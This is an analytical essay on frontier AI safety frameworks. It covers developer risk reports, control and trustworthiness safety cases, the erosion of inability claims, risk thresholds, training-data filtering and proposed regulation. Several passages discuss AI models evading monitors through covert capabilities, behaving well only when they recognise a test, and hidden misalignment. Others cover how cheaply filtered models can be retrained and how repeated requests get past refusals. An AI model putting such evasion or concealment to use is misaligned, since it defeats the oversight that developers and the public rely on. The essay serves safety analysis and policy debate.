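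The threshold led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. OpenAI had also paused a large training run after the Hugging Face incident, and restarted it on 28 August only after putting new safety requirements in place. But OpenAI wrote those requirements itself, decided that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and released the model, all within four weeks of its first finding. The framework leaves these judgements to OpenAI.

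### Arguments that can replace inability

The 2024 paper *Safety Cases*, by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, describes four kinds of argument that a developer can make for a model's safety. One is inability. The others are:

- **Control.** The model might be able to cause a catastrophe, but measures such as monitoring and restricted access would stop it.
- **Trustworthiness.** The model could cause a catastrophe even with those measures in place, but it reliably behaves as its developers intend.
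- **Deference.** AI advisers that have earned people's trust judge that the model is safe.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down this list as their models become more powerful. OpenAI's case for Astra combined control and trustworthiness.

In Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, Lawrence Chan of METR describes the move to control as a change from claiming that "the AI cannot do dangerous things" to claiming that it can't do them while people are watching it very closely. The tests change too. In a control evaluation, testers assume that the model is trying to defeat the protections and check whether it would succeed. Buck Shlegeris, whose organisation Redwood Research develops such tests, compares this approach to that of a bank, which assumes that some tellers are dishonest and makes it hard for them to steal.

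Anthropic's reports on sabotage by its own models show how inability has become a smaller part of the argument. Its 2025 pilot report relied on the weak capabilities of Claude Opus 4, although the company already considered them insufficient on their own. In February 2026, its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 made the more specific claim that the model could not undermine the tests of its alignment, partly because it was unreliable at complex tasks.

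Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 makes eight claims about the danger from misaligned models:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning roughly the ability to cause harm without anyone noticing.
2. The misalignment that Anthropic knows about is unlikely to do much harm.
3. Severe misalignment that affects a model everywhere and that nobody has noticed is very unlikely.
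4. Expected harm is low from unnoticed misalignment that appears only in some situations.
5. Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from the misalignment in claims 2 and 4.
6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent one from the misalignment in claim 3.
7. Anthropic has considered enough of the ways in which things could go wrong.
8. The risk that somebody deliberately makes a model misaligned is low.

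The first claim is about inability, the next three are mostly about trustworthiness, and the fifth and sixth are about control. This structure has an advantage over the cyber safety case of 2024, in which every link had to hold. Here a catastrophe generally requires several protections to fail together:

Pr(catastrophe) = Pr(capable) × Pr(misaligned, if capable) × Pr(safeguards fail, if both)

If the probabilities were 30%, 5% and 20%, for example, the result would be 0.3%. These invented figures illustrate why a company can accept a fair amount of doubt about each protection.

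The protections aren't independent, though. A model with strong covert capabilities is better at hiding misalignment from its testers and at evading monitors. If this raises the second probability to 15% and the third to 60%, their product with the first is 2.7%, nine times as high as before. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its argument that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

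The third claim needs particular care, because Anthropic is less confident that its safeguards would work if the claim is false. It supports the claim with four kinds of evidence: earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the way it trained these models, and its alignment tests. It judges that each makes hidden misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and that together they make it "very unlikely". Combining them is reasonable if they have different weaknesses. But if models had learned to behave well whenever they recognised a test, both the alignment tests and the record of earlier models could be misleading for the same reason.

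The same document contains a small step towards deference. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to internal documents and asked it to assess how honest the analysis was. *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), a Russian news article, reports that the model called the analysis mostly candid but found one section more reassuring than the full record justified. It also objected that Anthropic had left out the most informative incident. Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair. The model's approval is very weak evidence of its own safety, since a misaligned model might also approve. Its criticisms are more useful because people can check them.

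### When nobody is watching

A developer can argue that safeguards make a model safe only if the safeguards are running. In August, Anthropic disclosed that its biological classifiers had not run for eleven months on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* points out that the gap began in May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards. One route to the models therefore lacked the classifiers for the first eleven months in which they were meant to make up for Anthropic's doubts about the models' abilities.

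The cause was a software setting meant only for staff, which switched off the blocking and the logging. About 50,000 vetted contractors used the platforms. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the conversations, and it flagged 1,197 as suspicious, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. Staff read 62 closely and found no clear malicious use. Anthropic concluded that it was now more likely to have other problems it didn't know about.

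That conclusion is right, and the failure is easy to miss in advance. If a model is unable to do something, it is unable on every platform, including any the safety team has forgotten. A developer that relies on safeguards has to check them on every route people can use to reach the model, and Anthropic had not treated the contractor platforms as a source of risk in its previous assessment. However, a developer can find and fix a wrong software setting, which it can't do for an ability it wrongly judged absent.

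*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a commentary on a security blog, notes that Anthropic raised two of its four risk estimates, although neither went above "low". The company changed its estimate for known weapons because of the classifier gap. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company raised its misalignment estimate from "very low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

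Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the eight-claim argument on behalf of METR. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR questioned the methodology but agreed that the risk is low. Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the document. They could check whether the conclusion followed from the evidence Anthropic presented, but not whether the company had left something out, as the model itself had complained. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

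There are still good reasons to publish such an argument. Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of these documents, writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic voluntarily disclosed much that was new and some that was alarming. A bare statement that a model is below a threshold would have revealed none of this.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

A company can easily keep a precautionary rule while the required safeguards are practical. Anthropic could meet ASL-3, but it had left the higher levels largely undefined and came to doubt that it could reach them alone. RAND's report on protecting model weights describes the security needed against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". A company that has promised to pause until it has such security might have to stop indefinitely because a test couldn't establish whether its model is dangerous.

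In February 2026, before any of its models had reached those levels, Anthropic replaced the fixed safety levels for future models with a requirement for strong arguments that the risks are under control. It also dropped its pledge to pause whenever it lacked the required safeguards. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, with outside review in certain circumstances, and a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of goals that it grades itself on but does not treat as firm commitments.

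Besides arguing that careful companies shouldn't fall behind careless ones, Anthropic gave three reasons for changing the old structure. Its tests had left it in a "zone of ambiguity", governments had turned against regulation, and a single company would find the higher requirements very hard to meet. It could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels so that they were easy to reach, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

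Another argument for the change, unrelated to competitors, is that a company may be more honest about whether its model has passed a threshold if the penalty is smaller. If that finding would stop the company's work, everyone who conducts or interprets the tests has a reason to avoid it.

Critics regard the change as a broken promise. In a list of Anthropic's failings that Mowshowitz reproduces, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complains that the company abandoned its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop when it can't give enough assurance about risk. Others recall Anthropic employees telling them that the policy bound the company, and say that people made career decisions on that basis. They argue that the "then" half of the if-then rule was the point of the policy, and that a company was never committed if it can rewrite a commitment when it becomes inconvenient.

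Amodei defends the new policy as necessary for flexibility. He also argues that Anthropic can raise industry standards much more effectively if it stays at the frontier, and he cites decisions such as the delay of Mythos as evidence that the company still makes sacrifices.

Anthropic's point about ambiguity is sound, but it doesn't justify everything the company changed. If tests can't settle whether a model has passed a threshold, that is a reason to change how the company decides the question, for instance by letting outsiders decide it, but not a reason to do less once the model is judged to have passed. The case for dropping the pledge depends on the arguments about competitors and cost, which would apply just as much if the tests were perfect.

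The critics' objection is strongest on trust. The pledge was valuable to outsiders because it would bind Anthropic when stopping was expensive, and Anthropic withdrew it as that moment approached. The delay of Mythos is evidence of good intentions, but people planning around what a company will do next year can rely more on a commitment than on the company's past behavior.

### How one inability claim wore away

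Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research was the first important test of the new policy. In its *Risk Report* of February 2026, the company argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. This was essentially a claim that the model was unable to automate research, and it was based partly on a survey of staff about how they used the model.

METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and agreed with the conclusion, but found the evidence inadequate. The survey had too few participants and its questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR added that AI could speed up research considerably before it could replace researchers, which the argument had overlooked. METR accepted the conclusion only because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, namely its own tests and the absence of public reports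 that the model had automated any important field. Evidence of that last kind doesn't exist yet when a developer is deciding whether to release a model.

By August, Anthropic's models did so well on its best tests of research tasks that the tests were no longer informative. The company still rated the risk low and estimated that progress had sped up by less than the factor of two that its threshold requires. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low but says it is plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

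Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that, by METR's calculation, the numbers in Anthropic's private version implied a speedup of 1.97, the figure behind this disagreement. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold in July, but nobody can measure the pace of AI progress accurately enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

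METR had the same difficulty in its wider investigation, which drew on eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's data and staff. It estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The threshold falls well inside that interval. METR attributed most of the speedup to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, concluded from the findings that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

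Outsiders can't easily settle the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes as most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would show other developers how to go faster. He may well be right, and the problem is peculiar to this threshold. A company can demonstrate an attack on a browser to the browser's makers without helping its competitors, but evidence that AI speeds up research partly describes how to speed it up.

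On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic amended its stock-market filing again. It had previously warned that it might soon meet the threshold, and now said it had determined that it had met it, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had published a safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, in which it judged, with some uncertainty, that the model had not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the filing is about where Anthropic's research is going, while the safety report is about one model.

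Basing the decision on expectations lets a company act before a speedup appears in its benchmark scores, but outsiders can't test a forecast the way they can test a model. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

The immediate consequences were modest. Anthropic announced no pause and wrote that it was still evaluating the implications. Its policy lists plans for this threshold, such as keeping records of all critical development work and using AI to search those records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models. Anthropic also plans to make its internal search for jailbreaks more effective than the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to find them.

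This episode supports both sides of the argument about the pledge. Anthropic admitted to having met a threshold based on a forecast, without a demonstration that compelled it to, and it would have had much more reason to avoid admitting this if it had then been obliged to stop work. But the admission also obliged it to do much less than stop work.

### The forecast that inability arguments would fail

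In early 2025, Shlegeris told Transformer that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". He was right about the lower thresholds. Within months, Anthropic could no longer make this argument for known weapons. OpenAI could no longer make it for biology by July, or for cybersecurity by the following February.

In 2025, the arguments failed mostly because developers lost confidence in their tests, before anyone had publicly shown that the models were dangerous. Transformer had predicted that the arguments would fail because models would actually be able to take dangerous actions. Clear public evidence of an ability at one of the highest thresholds came only with Astra, about a year and a half after that forecast.

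Chan worried at the time that developers were "not at all" ready for what came next, because tests of safeguards were rudimentary and had no common standard. Developers have since written much fuller arguments, and Anthropic's August document runs to 186 pages. But OpenAI was still working with industry partners on a common scale for rating jailbreaks when it declared Astra Critical, so readers had no such scale for comparing its results with another company's.

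A few inability claims remain. Anthropic still relies on one for novel chemical and biological weapons. In November, it also judged that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to replacing all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers, which is the other way to reach the threshold for automated AI research.

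## What could replace or complete thresholds as a specification?

When a developer can no longer claim that its model is unable to do X, its framework requires "adequate" safeguards, usually without defining "adequate". The frameworks also don't specify how much danger a model below the threshold is allowed to add. To fill these gaps, researchers and lawmakers have proposed that developers specify how much harm they are willing to risk, how well their safeguards must work, or what a model may be trained on. Some proposals would also take the final decision away from the developer.

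### Limits on risk

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes that companies and regulators define risk thresholds, which limit how likely a harm of a given size may be. For example, a company might promise that releasing a model will not raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than 0.1 percentage points.

Other industries already use such limits. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents a plane from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear industry treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million.

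A risk threshold would make "significantly help" measurable, because help would count as significant once it added more expected harm than the threshold allows. A company could also apply the same standard to weapons and cyberattacks. At present, one capability threshold may unintentionally permit far more risk than another. But the company would need to estimate the risk to show that it meets the threshold, and test results provide only a small part of that estimate.

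Take again the example of science graduates who attempt a safe stand-in for one stage of weapon-making, where a model's help raises the success rate from 5% to 9%. To convert that increase of four percentage points into a probability of harm, the company could multiply four numbers:

added attacks per year = people who try × added chance of completing the tested stage × chance of completing every other stage × chance that the attack kills 1,000 people

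Only one figure in this table comes from the trial. The rest are invented to show how much depends on them.

| Input | Where it comes from | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who try each year | Guess | 2 | 20 | 100 |
| Added chance at the tested stage | Trial | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Chance of completing every other stage | Guess | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| Chance that the attack kills 1,000 people | Guess | 2% | 10% | 30% |
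| **Added attacks per year** | | **0.000016** | **0.004** | **0.24** |

The highest estimate is 15,000 times the lowest, although the model and the trial are the same in every column. For comparison, British regulators consider a one in 10,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people during the transport of dangerous substances unacceptable, according to a survey cited by Koessler and colleagues. The middle estimate is 40 times that limit, while the low one is about a sixth of it. Even the 4% is uncertain, since it comes from a proxy task.

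The same calculation can be run backwards to derive a capability threshold from an acceptable risk. Under the British limit, the model may raise the success rate at the tested stage by at most 0.1 percentage points with the middle guesses, or 25 points with the low guesses. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial could not exclude a gain of 7 points, so it could have shown that a model met the 25-point threshold but not the 0.1-point threshold.

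Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies work backward from risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds, because estimates of risk from AI are still too unreliable to be the sole basis for a decision. They also warn that a company with a limit to meet has an incentive to produce low estimates. As one remedy, they suggest asking different assessors about each stage of an attack, so that no single assessor can easily skew the overall estimate.

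A risk threshold needs a baseline, as a claim about uplift does. Koessler and colleagues generally favour counting only the risk that AI adds, but they warn that companies may behave recklessly if each expects its competitors to do so.

My four-number formula would be too simple for real use, since a model that helps with one stage probably helps with others too. -- 

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) suggests handling such links with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams in which each event's probability depends on the events leading to it. Assessors can replace a guess with data and see how the overall estimate changes. The network makes guesses easier to find and correct, but the estimate still depends on them until data is available.

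### Publishing the guesses

Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that companies should publish numbers anyway. The essay is part of a Machine Intelligence Research Institute series in which writers give their own views. They reviewed five frameworks, the latest from March 2025, and found that none stated how much risk the company would accept after applying its safeguards or included a plan to estimate that risk.

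They want a framework to produce probabilities for four things:

- The company fails to foresee a dangerous capability.
- It foresees the capability but fails to detect it.
- It detects the capability but can't provide adequate protection.
- A catastrophe happens despite all the protection available.

The first item addresses a fault that better tests can't fix. An inability claim covers only the dangers on the company's list, so a company that relies on it assumes that everything else is safe enough. Collman and colleagues give the example of highly persuasive AI, which Anthropic left out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the risk well enough. They reply that poor understanding doesn't show the risk is small and is a reason to state a wide range of uncertainty.

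Collman and colleagues expect critics to attack any figures the companies publish, and see this as a large part of the purpose of publishing them. If a company published the table above, a terrorism researcher could dispute the figure of 20 people and a microbiologist could dispute the 5%, whereas the words "very unlikely" would give them little to dispute. They also predict that honest figures would show that continued development is reckless, and think this is why companies don't publish them.

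A company meets this demand by publishing its figures, its reasoning and any later corrections. This is easier than meeting a binding risk threshold, because the company can publish a poor estimate without basing a release decision on it. The main danger is false precision, since readers may remember "0.4% a year" and forget that the uncertainty range ran from almost nothing to 24%.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate.

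### Thresholds defined by outcomes

Meta's 2025 framework starts from the outcomes Meta wants to prevent. One, as Jackson and colleagues set out, is an automated attack that takes over a company-sized network protected according to best practice. Meta then describes a scenario in which such an attack takes little time or costs much less than it would on the black market, and lists the abilities a model would need.

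Specifying an outcome gives assessors a better idea of which abilities matter. A model that writes excellent attack code but can't navigate a network wouldn't produce this outcome. The black-market price also provides a baseline, which many capability thresholds lack.

Magic, a start-up that builds programming models, is even more specific about resources. One of its thresholds describes a malicious actor with the skills of a talented computer-science undergraduate who has "a substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure, given three months and $1 million of computing power. Testers therefore know roughly how much effort to match, but they still have to decide what chance is substantial.

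Specifying an outcome changes the wording of a threshold more than the evidence used to test it. Nobody can wait for the outcome to happen, so the evidence still comes from proxy tasks. For the network attack, Meta's enabling ability is solving complex capture-the-flag challenges as well as a professional.

Outcomes also depend on people the developer doesn't control. Another of Meta's outcomes is the automated exploitation of unknown flaws in popular software before defenders can find and patch them. If defenders get better tools, a model that was above this threshold could fall below it without changing. That is sensible if the aim is to limit harm, but the developer has to keep measuring what defenders can do as well as what the model can do.

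### Pairing each danger with a required protection

Stelling and colleagues recommend a structure that specifies what counts as "adequate" protection. A *key risk indicator* measures how dangerous a model is, and a *key control indicator* measures how well the protections work. If the risk indicator reaches a set level, the control indicator must reach its own set level, or the company pauses. The company must also use a risk model to show why that pair of levels keeps the danger within its limit.

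For example, a company might decide that once a model can take over a simulated corporate network in one run out of ten, its monitoring must catch 99% of staged attacks within five minutes. OpenAI's requirements for Astra had this form but no numbers. Safeguards had to "robustly" prevent misuse and "quickly" detect unauthorised actions.

The risk calculation can supply the share of would-be attackers that safeguards must stop from getting the model's help. In the middle column of the table, the model adds 0.004 attacks a year. The British limit is 0.0001, so safeguards would have to stop 97.5% of them. With the high guesses they would have to stop 99.96%, and with the low guesses the company would meet the limit without safeguards.

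This figure counts people rather than requests, and the difference matters. If a model refuses 97.5% of requests, and each request is an independent attempt, someone who makes 100 requests has a 92% chance of getting at least one answer. A company that published only its refusal rate per request could appear to meet the requirement while failing it badly.

Paired indicators turn half of the if-then rule into a positive specification, much as SUBSAFE lists what each part of a submarine must withstand. But the claim that attackers can't get past the classifiers is still negative, so testers can again miss a method that someone else finds. The advantage is that a company running the model on its own servers can repair a classifier after it fails.

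Anthropic has replaced fixed levels of protection for future models with a requirement for strong arguments. Such a requirement is easier to adapt than a fixed number, but also easier to reinterpret once a valuable model is waiting for release. Stelling and colleagues found that companies tend to promise to develop protections later, so outsiders have nothing to check beforehand.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

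A developer could also try to make a model incapable of a dangerous task by removing dangerous material from its training data. The specification would then cover that data, which an auditor can search. The inability would also have a known cause, so the developer wouldn't have to infer it only from the model's failures in tests.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on language models with 6.9 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. They trained each model from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with or without filtering.

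The filter had up to two stages. The first searched documents for terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents related to biological threats. Depending on the version, the filter then either removed documents with two or more of these terms or passed them to a small classifier for a decision. The strictest version used only the list of terms and removed 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training. The classifier added less than 1% to the computing power needed for training.

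O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on multiple-choice biology questions that experts had written as a harmless proxy for knowledge useful in weapon-making. The filtered models did much worse on these questions than the unfiltered one, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. When O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, the models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text. That was over ten times as much training as models withstood when they were protected only after their original training.

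But when O'Brien and colleagues put the missing information into the prompt, as a search tool might, the filtered models could use it. Another technique, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, helped prevent this. None of the defences they tested withstood an attack that combined further training with information in the prompt. Filtering therefore doesn't stop a model from explaining the right scientific papers to a user who already has them, which may be all the user needs.

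Ten thousand training steps are also cheap. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing the protection in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100, assuming the attacker has suitable text and knows how to train a model.

Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences instead of words. The models had between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, and filtering worked better on the larger ones. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. Yet training the filtered models on the removed viral families restored the lost performance, and the computing time cost at most about $80 even for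 the largest model.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make relearning harder. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and filtered medical documents out of the training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting them.

With Glarou and Jaggi's method, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to bring their largest model, which has about a billion parameters, back to the unfiltered model's level on such papers. With filtering alone, 0.10 million tokens were enough. The method's advantage over filtering alone grew from threefold in the smallest model to twentyfold in the largest, which is encouraging if the trend continues. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the tokens used in the model's original training.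 The method also did more damage to the model's knowledge of biology, the nearest subject that Glarou and Jaggi wanted to keep, than to its general knowledge.

Judging by these experiments, filtering probably makes a model less useful to a novice who can only type questions, even one who has jailbroken it. It doesn't make the model unable to help someone with $100, the right data and some skill in training models, so it can't support a strong claim of inability for a model whose weights are public. Filtering also seems poorly suited to preventing help with cyberattacks, because the skills needed to attack software and to repair it overlap so much.

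Filtering also creates a risk of censorship. *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) points out that a government could use the same methods to remove historical events or viewpoints from training data. If it filtered a public dataset, it could influence companies' models without their knowledge. An auditor would therefore have to check both whether the filter removed the dangerous material and what else it removed.

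### Mathematical proof

The most ambitious proposal would replace testing with proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, describes a system with three parts. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect the world. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof that the AI meets the specification, or a bound on the probability that it fails to, in a form others can check.

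A proof that a system never produces a forbidden output would, unlike a test, cover cases nobody has tried. Such proofs could suit narrow systems well. For example, if an AI controls a machine that makes DNA, engineers could prove that the machine never produces a sequence on a list of known pathogens, because the output is a string of letters that a program can compare with the list.

But people want the machine never to make anything that could start an epidemic, and a new sequence might start one without resembling any on the list. To define "could start an epidemic" mathematically, engineers would need to describe what a sequence does in a human body, how the infection spreads and how people react to it. Nobody has a model of all this that is accurate enough to base a proof on.

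The proof also depends on the world model being correct. If the model of infection is wrong, the machine can still produce a deadly virus even though the proof is flawless. Engineers can reduce this danger with a cautious specification, such as permitting only sequences known to be harmless, but that makes the machine useless for much new research. For a general-purpose assistant, a comparable list of permitted answers would rule out almost everything people use it for.

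### What the law requires

All these specifications depend on who decides whether a company has met them. Stelling and colleagues found that seven of the twelve companies gave internal auditors no role in their frameworks. The median company scored zero for having a senior executive responsible for risk. Many companies keep discretion over important decisions by using phrases such as "as appropriate".

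California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. This sets the severity part of a risk threshold but gives no numerical probability. Developers choose their own capability thresholds and may change them if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. They must describe how they use outside assessors, but the law doesn't require them to commission an audit. Stelling and colleagues write that it remains unclear what would count as violating a framework.

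A vague framework is also harder to violate. Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. He takes this as a sign that companies will, if necessary, write one document for the law and another to work by.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely adopts California's approach of requiring developers to publish and follow their own frameworks, but it sets a shorter deadline for reporting serious incidents.

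The European Union's code of practice goes further. Companies that sign it still write their own risk tiers, but they must justify them and send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. They must also generally have independent outsiders evaluate their models, with exceptions such as when they can't find anyone qualified.

None of these three sets of rules contains a dangerous-capability threshold that the developer cannot change. The technical limits that lawmakers have set are mostly for training computation. De Mooy (2026) gives the figures as 10²⁵ operations for the EU's AI Act and 10²⁶ for the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a bill before the US Congress, in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework*. She considers such figures useful for deciding which models to examine, but not as a definition of risk.

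The US government may have capability criteria of its own, but developers can't read them. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary review in which companies give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. In August the White House planned to keep the framework for these reviews secret. De Mooy accepts that some tests must be classified, but argues that the government should publish which capabilities trigger a review. The government did something similar for encryption when it stated the relevant key lengths in export rules but kept its methods of assessment secret.

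### Amodei's proposal

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed that public authorities should have the final say. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines legislation based on five principles, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises:

- Companies would have to assess risks before they release a frontier model, and also when they start training one or using it internally. They would have to disclose serious incidents.
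- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test and audit models. Authorities could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, even from internal use.
- Independent evaluators would work inside companies with access close to an employee's.
- After a large gain in capability, a company would have to wait roughly 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve the next one. A regulator could extend the wait.
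- Authorities could block the training or deployment of a model that reached a certain capability level without matching safety and security.

The last principle keeps the if-then rule but would let an authority overrule the company's own verdict on its model and protections. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, quotes the essay as referring to "certain capability thresholds". Lawmakers would still have to define these thresholds, and would face the same problems with words like "significantly" that the companies have.

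The waiting period depends less on capability tests. An auditor can check from records whether a company waited 60 days far more easily than whether AI has doubled the rate of progress. Someone would still have to decide which gains in capability are large enough to trigger the wait, and what counts as using a model to improve its successor. The wait also only gives people time to look, without requiring them to find anything.

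Anthropic has begun to apply weaker versions of these ideas to itself. It is trying out a 14-day wait, during which it may still use a new model for safety and security research if it has judged the model safe for internal use. It also postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January, and says it will wait longer if its protections aren't good enough by then. Anthropic can reverse either decision, so neither is a substitute for the law Amodei proposes.

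Mowshowitz supports mandatory risk assessments and independent audits of them, but doubts that lawmakers can specify an assessment that a determined company couldn't game. He reports that evaluators inside the companies have not received the full employee-like access they were promised, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets.

Others want a prohibition. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s Not Enough to Stop Danger of Superintelligence* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is "too powerful for humans to control". Under the ban, no safeguard would make such a system acceptable, so there would be no dispute over which safeguards are adequate. But enforcing it would require someone to decide, preferably before the system exists, whether humans could control it.
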